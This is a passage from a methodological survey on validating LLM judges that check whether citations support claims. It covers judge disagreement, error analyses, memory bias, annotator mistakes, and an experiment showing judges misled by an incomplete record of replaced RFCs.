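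Two judges can understand a source equally well and still disagree about how closely a claim must follow it. In the video audit, all three judges received the same prompt, which defines an "overstated" claim as one that exaggerates the certainty or scope of the evidence, for example by changing "might" to "is". But the prompt also has a "gist" rule that counts a claim as supported if it accurately summarizes the video's topic, action or prediction.

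Suppose a speaker in a video says that a supplement might help some people sleep, and the claim is that the supplement helps people sleep. A judge that relies on the gist rule could accept the claim, while one that focuses on the missing "might" and "some" would reject it, even though neither misread the transcript.

GPT-5.2 applied the stricter standard far more often than the other two. For two of the three subject areas, the table shows the percentage of all claims in that area rejected as "overstated" and the percentage rejected for any other reason.

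| | All rejections | Overstated | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| General: Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| General: GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Economic: Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| Economic: Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.1 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Economic: GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |

Without the "overstated" label, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini on general questions shrinks from 12.7 to 1.8 points, and on economic questions GPT-5.2 rejects slightly fewer claims than Gemini. GPT-5.2 also rejected 12 claims that the first annotator considered supported, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this too to its stricter reading of "overstated" in borderline cases.

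The split is only rough, because the judges don't use the labels consistently. The share of autistic people with a certain subtype was 19% in one video but 14% in the claim. GPT-5.2 labelled the claim "overstated" and Grok labelled it "unverifiable", although the number is wrong. Some disagreements are also reading errors. Grok accepted a claim that nail changes in a genetic disorder become less *severe* from finger to finger, when the video said they become less *frequent*.

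Agreement between judges can hide such differences when almost every claim is supported. Gemini and Grok agreed on more than 96% of claims, but each rejected only about 5%, so they would agree on 91% by chance. At 96% agreement, kappa would be only about 0.55.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two other judges on all their claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 55% of the claims fully supported, compared with 53% for GPT-5 mini and 43% for Grok 4.3. Since the annotators were more lenient than DeepSeek, Grok is probably much too strict by their standard. The four highest-scoring models ranked in the same order under all three judges, so the ranking at the top is more reliable than the rates.

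### From checked labels to published figures

A judge can agree closely with people and still produce a misleading result, because the annotators check only the labels. The evidence given to the judge may be incomplete, for example. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello reran Gemini 3 Flash with access to the videos on 997 claims, about half of which the original verdicts had marked as supported. It accepted 62.6%, which suggests that about a quarter of the claims originally rejected had support that was missing from the text. Annotators who read only that text would have agreed with many of those rejections.

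Human checks can also miss errors in how a program pairs claims with citations. For three of the five providers in *Verified Misguidance*, the program took the last two sentences before each citation marker as the claim. If the citation was meant only for the second sentence, an unsupported first sentence could make a good citation look bad. An annotator who receives the same two sentences can't correct this.

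The scoring rule is also a separate choice. *Verified Misguidance* rates support from 1 to 5 and counts only 1 and 2 as failures. "Contradicted" scores 3, so a citation whose source argues the opposite is not among the 30.6% that the paper counts as fidelity failures.

A judge's small errors also add up when a study reports on whole responses. SourceCheckup's judge rated half or more of the responses as not fully supported. In *Verified Misguidance*, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed the fidelity test, but 62.9% of its responses contained at least one failure, because a response had 12.7 citations on average. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of good citations, and its errors were independent, it would fail at least one citation in about a third of responses with 13 good citations.

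Finally, a human check validates a judge only on the kind of text that people checked. *LegalCiteTrust* gave one system the full results of the citation checks and had it revise its reports. The system's trust score, which combines existence, fidelity and applicability, rose from 0.74 to 0.89. Some of this is surely real improvement, but the system had also adapted to the evaluation, like the filtered systems at TREC 2025, so people would need to check the revised reports separately.

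### What a validation report needs to state

Readers need enough information to recalculate the result, which requires more than a single kappa. A useful report on a human check states:

- The exact version of the judge, its full prompt and its settings. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took the majority of three verdicts for each claim, and a single call might agree with people less often.
- Who the annotators were, how many labelled each item, what instructions and evidence they had, and whether they could see the judge's verdict.
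- How the researchers chose the sample, with the number of items for each verdict in both the sample and the full set. Reweighting is impossible without these numbers.
- The complete confusion matrix for each annotator. Zhang and colleagues print all of theirs, which is why it is possible to see that their judge erred only on the strict side.
- How often people agreed with each other on a mixture of verdicts. The two annotators in the video audit shared 49 claims, which the paper elsewhere calls "flagged". If the judge had rejected all of them, their 88% agreement says nothing about claims that it accepted.
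- The main result after reweighting, with a confidence interval, alongside the uncorrected figure.
- Error rates for each system, if the paper compares systems, or at least for those with very different mixtures of verdicts.

Sample size matters most for the judge's most common verdict, because a small error rate there affects many claims. If the video audit had checked 300 accepted claims and found no errors, it would be likely that no more than about 1% of all accepted claims, or 114, lacked support. Gemini would then have caught at least 82% of the unsupported claims. Using the same effort to check 250 more rejected claims instead would have left that lower limit at about 42%.

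## What the errors show

To learn why a judge makes mistakes, which agreement statistics don't show, researchers read the mistakes along with any explanations the judge wrote and sort them by apparent cause. Yue and colleagues did this for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the New Bing answers, and Li and colleagues for 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made on AttributionBench when it explained before labelling.

Yue and colleagues examined all of GPT-4's zero-shot errors. They report only percentages, but these are consistent with a total of 36 errors, as is GPT-4's error rate of 14.9% on 242 items. The table shows shares of all answers, converted from the shares of errors. The conversion is approximate for ChatGPT because its error rate ranged from 38% to 55% depending on the prompt, and the table uses the average, 45%.

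| Apparent cause | ChatGPT: share of errors | ChatGPT: share of all answers | GPT-4: share of errors | GPT-4: share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the source's content | 79.4% | 36% | 33.3% | 5% |
| Missed a detail | 13.8% | 6% | 30.6% | 5% |
| Misunderstood the task or labels | – | – | 22.2% | 3% |
| Failed at a symbolic comparison | 6.8% | 3% | 13.9% | 2% |

GPT-4 made far fewer errors than ChatGPT, almost entirely because it overlooked the source far less often. The other types of error therefore make up a larger share of its total. Missed details, for example, account for a much larger share of GPT-4's errors than of ChatGPT's, even though GPT-4 didn't miss details more often.

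### Missed details

One New Bing answer states that in the early 1800s people believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhoea. The cited text describes a doctor who recommended tomatoes for these complaints and published recipes for ketchup in pill form. Yue and colleagues labelled the answer extrapolatory, probably because the text they print gives no date. GPT-4 labelled it attributable, and its explanation repeated "in the early 1800s" as if the date came from the source.

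Li and colleagues put 66.0% of the 321 errors they classified in the same category. In their example, the claim is that a man was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor. The evidence describes him as a Party leader who fell out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, although a politician can fall out of favour without betraying anyone.

The 66.0% is not comparable with GPT-4's 30.6%, because the two teams define the category differently. Yue and colleagues mainly mean numbers, dates and times. Li and colleagues add names, places, events, logical connections and failures to summarise or infer. Their category therefore includes opposite mistakes:

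| | Most common mistake | Second most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False support | Missing a detail in the claim (43%) | Making an unjustified connection (41%) |
| Missed support | Misreading or ignoring a detail in the evidence (46%) | Failing to make an inference that people make easily (39%) |

Telling a judge not to read too much into the evidence might prevent some unjustified inferences, but it could also discourage the inferences it needs to recognise support. This may be why Li and colleagues' stricter prompts mostly replaced one type of error with the other.

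Li and colleagues' sampling also affects the percentages. They took 25 errors of each type from each of the four largest datasets, and every error from the three smallest. False support makes up about 57% of this sample but about 71% of all GPT-3.5's errors on the benchmark, based on the published error rates. If missed details are more common in one type of error than in the other, their share of all errors differs from 66.0%.

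Thakur and colleagues describe two similar weaknesses in GPT-4o at TREC but don't count how often they occurred. The model sometimes treated related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent. It also sometimes overlooked information at the end of an answer sentence, and so chose full support when the evidence backed only the beginning.

### Close numbers and negative claims

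Another New Bing answer gives the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, citing the job site Indeed. The cited page gives $132,147. Yue and colleagues labelled this contradictory, but GPT-4 accepted it because the two figures were "very close". They classify GPT-4's error as a failure to distinguish "equal" from "approximately equal".

The difference is $217, or 0.16%, which hardly matters to someone considering a job. Indeed also updates the average on the page, so New Bing may have read an earlier version. But the answer gives an exact figure that the page doesn't support. The page would have supported a claim of "about $132,000". Yue and colleagues suggest giving judges external tools for numerical and logical operations. Such a tool could calculate the difference reliably, but the prompt would still have to specify how large a difference is acceptable.

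ChatGPT also made a more obvious mistake. The claim was that Andrew Ng is an author of the paper *Generative Agents*. The evidence listed the paper's six authors, and Ng was not among them, but ChatGPT replied that the reference "clearly states" that he is one of them.

A judge can check for the wrong thing when a claim is negative. One answer states that Rockstar Games has not officially announced a release date for the video game GTA 6. The source estimates late 2024 and notes that there is no official confirmation, so the human label is attributable. GPT-4 labeled the answer extrapolatory on the grounds that the source did not confirm an official announcement. It seems to have looked for evidence of an announcement, when the claim was that there had been none. Yue and colleagues count this among the 22.2% of errors in which GPT-4 misunderstood the task or the logical relations behind the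 labels.

### Remembered knowledge

Yue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have made its largest group of errors by relying on what it learned in training instead of the source. In their example, the claim is that ketchup was sold as a remedy in the 1830s, but the source begins with Henry Heinz's recipe in the 1870s and does not mention medicine. ChatGPT replied that the source supported the claim.

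Memory could explain this error, since the story of medicinal ketchup is popular. But ChatGPT could also have taken the information from the claim in the prompt and wrongly attributed it to the source. The error about Andrew Ng fits the second explanation better, because the claim is false and the paper appeared in April 2023, too late for ChatGPT to have learned about it in training. Yue and colleagues also deliberately included facts from after 2021, which ChatGPT could remember little about. The 79.4% therefore measures how often ChatGPT seemed to disregard the source, not how often it relied on memory.

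McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested the role of memory more directly. They used pairs of short statements from an NLI dataset called Levy/Holt and proceeded in three steps:

1. They asked a model whether each hypothesis was true, without showing it the premise. They call a hypothesis *attested* if the model considers it true.
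2. They asked the model whether the premise entailed the hypothesis, and compared its answers for attested and other hypotheses.
3. They repeated the comparison after replacing each premise with a random one.

The third step matters because true hypotheses might be more common among genuine entailments, which would produce a correlation in the second step even if the model never used its memory. With a random premise, answering "entails" is a false-support error whether or not the hypothesis is true. The models still made this error more often when they considered the hypothesis true.

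This is much stronger evidence than a list of mistakes, since the random premises did not support the attested hypotheses any more than the others. But attested hypotheses might also differ from the others in wording or general plausibility, which could affect the answer.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this bias to an older problem, in which trained NLI classifiers could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. The classifiers had learned accidental patterns in their labelled training data, whereas the language models' bias comes from facts they learned in pre-training. The paper lists two remedies from earlier work on other tasks: adding counterfactual examples and replacing names with general types, such as "person" or "city". Its own method has the model generate factual alternatives to the original question and uses the answers as additional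 evidence.

Replacing names can also test whether a judge relies on them. If it accepts a claim about a famous person but rejects the same claim when both the claim and the evidence use an invented name, its decision depended on the name. Invented names work better for this than general types such as "person", which can make a sentence harder to read.

These experiments used short statements and older models, but newer judges may have the same weakness. *Judging against the Reference* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare answers with a reference answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports that judges given a wrong reference answer often ignored it. We would expect this if the judges preferred what they remembered, though grading against a short reference answer is easier than checking a citation against a page.

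Yue and colleagues' simulated contradictions could be used to test directly whether a judge of attribution relies on memory. Some pair a false answer with a genuine passage, and others pair a true answer with an altered passage. Memory would help a judge reject the first kind but make it more likely to accept the second, so a judge that does much worse on the second kind is probably relying on memory. The published results combine both kinds into one score.

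### Silence read as contradiction

Saeed and Razniewski warn that a judge without clear instructions may label a claim "refuted" when the evidence merely doesn't mention it, which would make a writer's missing evidence look like factual errors. Their prompt therefore allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim. Worked examples show the difference:

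| Claim | Evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The school opened in 1920 | It opened in 1850 | Refuted |
| The school opened in 1920 | It is in Paris and offers art programmes | Insufficient |

As a further safeguard, a program searches the explanation of every "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and "not specified", and changes the label to "insufficient" if it finds one. It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

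The 2.3% covers only cases that remained despite the rule in the prompt and whose explanations contained one of the listed phrases, so it does not estimate how often judges confuse claims the source does not mention with claims it contradicts. The search can also relabel a real contradiction by mistake, since a judge might correctly explain that the source does not mention 1920 because it gives 1850.

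The human check suggests that more cases remain. The annotator rejected 6 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to the difficulty of telling a contradiction from a missing statement. If even half of the six were such cases, the automatic search missed most of them.

This error has no effect when a study merges contradiction and insufficient evidence into one label. The opposite error is more serious for citation checks. Yue and colleagues found that judges that missed a contradiction most often labelled the claim attributable, so the reader would get no warning.

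### Shared themes read as partial support

Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose partial support when the passage shared a theme with the sentence but supported none of its content. This could help explain why GPT-4o used that label more often than the assessors did.

The published example with this combination of labels does not clearly show such an error. The answer sentence says that as Taylor Swift matured, she became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices. The cited passage quotes a source who calls her inexperienced during her relationship with Jake Gyllenhaal but "way less naive" now. The assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o's label seems better, because the passage supports "less naive" but doesn't mention whether she became more discerning.

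Thakur and colleagues give no count of thematic errors. GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose no support for 15.1% of the pairs that assessors labelled from scratch, about 1,020 in total. Thematic errors are probably only some of these, since the group also includes cases like the Swift sentence. An independent person who reviewed a sample of all disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor.

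### Faults on the human side

In Li and colleagues' sample, 26.8% of the apparent errors arose because GPT-3.5 and the annotators worked from different information. The annotators had often read the whole web page and the preceding claims, while GPT-3.5 received only short extracts. A label can therefore be correct for the page but impossible to justify from the extract. Li and colleagues divide these cases into missing information or unclear references (15.6%) and problems with the label itself (11.2%).

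| | Missing information or unclear reference | Problem with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars* | Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002 |
| Evidence | An article about season 16, in which "Pickler and her partner" won | By 2026, Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier |
| Human label | Not attributable | Attributable |
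| GPT-3.5's label | Attributable | Not attributable |

Both classifications are disputable. Li and colleagues consider "Pickler" ambiguous, but few readers of an article about season 16 would think of anyone except Kellie Pickler, so GPT-3.5 had good reason to accept the claim. In the second case, they argue that the extract cannot justify the human label, but 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the label is correct and GPT-3.5 failed to do the subtraction. Its explanation gave the year as 1994, which is not in the evidence. An error analysis also depends on human judgement, so it needs the same checks as the original labels, such as having a second person sort the errors independently.

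GPT-3.5 disagreed with the human label on about 28% of the benchmark's items. If the sample were representative, mismatched information would affect about 7.5% of all items (0.268 × 0.28). Li and colleagues caution against treating these cases as wrong labels, because the annotators may have used context properly. Even so, a judge that made none of the other errors might score only about 92%. As judges improve, these cases will make up a growing share of the remaining disagreements.

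The obvious remedy is to show the judge the same text the annotators saw. The full page is the right text for testing whether a reader could verify the claim by following the link, and the extract is right for testing whether that passage is sufficient on its own.

Assessors also make ordinary reading mistakes. Thakur and colleagues found cases at TREC where an assessor chose "no support" although the middle or end of the passage directly confirmed the sentence. Most such mistakes are probably among the 5.9% of from-scratch pairs for which GPT-4o chose "full support" and the assessor chose "no support". In other cases, an assessor chose "full support" for a sentence that the passage did not support at all. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these assessors relied on their own knowledge of the topic, and Yue and colleagues suspect the same of ChatGPT, but neither study tested this.

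Faulty instructions can produce errors that careful reading would not prevent. For example, the swapped definitions in AttrScore's printed guidelines would ruin a three-label comparison but not a two-label one.

### When both labels are defensible

Some disagreements involve no mistake by either side. If a reasonable reading of the instructions and the evidence can lead to either label, the item is ambiguous, and choosing one label as correct hides the ambiguity. The Amazon salary item is ambiguous unless the instructions set a tolerance for numbers. The "became a traitor" item is not ambiguous, because falling out of favour is a weaker statement than becoming a traitor.

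Shah and colleagues describe an ambiguous case in a related task, where judges check whether a cited RFC, one of the internet's numbered technical specifications, is still in force. RFC 8210 introduced a new version of a protocol specified in RFC 6810. The publisher's index lists RFC 8210 as an update, not a replacement, so RFC 6810 officially remains in force. All four judges objected to an answer that cited RFC 6810. Their objections count as false alarms in the scoring, but someone who asks which document specifies the protocol might well prefer RFC 8210.

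Researchers can detect ambiguity by giving the same evidence and instructions to several people who work independently. If they all reject the judge's label, the judge is probably wrong, but if they are divided, the instructions may be incomplete. Researchers can then add a rule, such as a tolerance for numbers, and have both the people and the judge label the item again. If the disagreement disappears, the missing rule caused it. If it remains, people may understand the claim differently, and reporting the split is then more accurate than reporting a majority label.

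### From error counts to causes

Error counts help in deciding what to fix. They can show that GPT-4 often accepts claims with unsupported details, or that a benchmark's extracts leave out too much. But they cannot establish why a judge made a mistake, since several causes can produce the same wrong label. The judge's explanation does not establish the cause either, because it may only justify a label the model reached in some other way.

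Someone who reads only a judge's errors will also miss correct labels it gave for the wrong reason. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the answer and its citation, and had to identify answers citing a document that a newer one had replaced. It objected to all 24 such answers but gave the correct reason for only 11.

To establish a cause, researchers need to change one feature of the input and leave the rest alone. If the label changes more often than it does between repeated runs on the same input, the changed feature is responsible. The suspected causes of error in citation checks suggest different changes:

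| Suspected cause | Change to the input | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered knowledge | Use invented names in both claim and evidence | The judge accepts fewer unsupported claims |
| Missing the end of a sentence | Move the unsupported detail to the beginning | The judge notices the detail more often |
| Tolerance for close numbers | Increase the difference in steps | The judge accepts small differences and rejects large ones |
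| Silence read as contradiction | Delete the statement that contradicts the claim | The judge still chooses "refuted" |
| Shared theme | Substitute a passage on the same topic that backs nothing in the claim | The judge still chooses "partial support" |

Shah and colleagues found this kind of problem in a pilot with Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model. Qwen correctly objected to 42 of 48 answers that cited a replaced document. The researchers then changed the date in each question to one before the replacement, which made the same answers correct, but Qwen still objected to 43 of the 48. Although its first score looked good, it was apparently reacting to the presence of an old document without properly comparing the dates.

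### An incomplete record

In November 2026, Shah and colleagues altered a judge's inputs to study whether it relies on the documents or on a summary of their status. The judge had to decide whether a cited RFC was still in force, not whether a passage supported a claim. But the setup resembles a citation check in which the judge receives other information with the evidence, such as a label from another program.

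Each judge received a question, an answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of two RFCs. One question asked which document specified "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" in October 2026. The answer cited RFC 6312 from July 2011, which RFC 6342 replaced a month later under the same title. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. They counted a faulty citation as caught only if the judge gave the right reason.

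In some conditions, the judge also saw a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. With a correct record, every judge caught at least 47 of 48 faulty citations, but a lookup in the record would have caught them all. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

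| Information besides the two documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer replaced documents with the incomplete record than with no record. In most of the missed cases, they approved the answer without raising a problem. The wording "no replacement recorded" is literally true of an incomplete record, but it did little to reduce the additional misses.

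Since the question, the answer and the documents stayed the same, the added line must have caused the drop. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because no judge gained any catches when the record was present. The drop also recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements. Across both selections, which covered 36 distinct replacements, catches fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude.

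Calling the line an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma. But it also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 citations of such documents without a record, none with the record, and 8 again when the warning was added. It therefore seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on its own reading, without weighing the two in each case.

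The experiment doesn't establish why the judges followed the record. Shah and colleagues suggest that a judge may reasonably trust an official-looking record, that a short, explicit line may attract more attention than two abstracts, or that the judge may treat the line as part of the question. The warning's success favours trust as the explanation for three of the judges, because the line remained just as short and prominent.

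Some judges may also have detected the conflict without reporting it. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faulty citations. The other three judges chose it for zero to three. This exploratory test used a single wording, but it suggests that restricting a judge's replies can hide problems it would otherwise report.

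The size of the effect may differ for other documents. A new RFC often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces, which makes the replacement relatively easy to infer. When the titles differed, even judges without a record missed more replacements, and Gemma caught only 2 of 15. A contract amendment may look nothing like the original contract, so a judge might miss it even without a misleading record.
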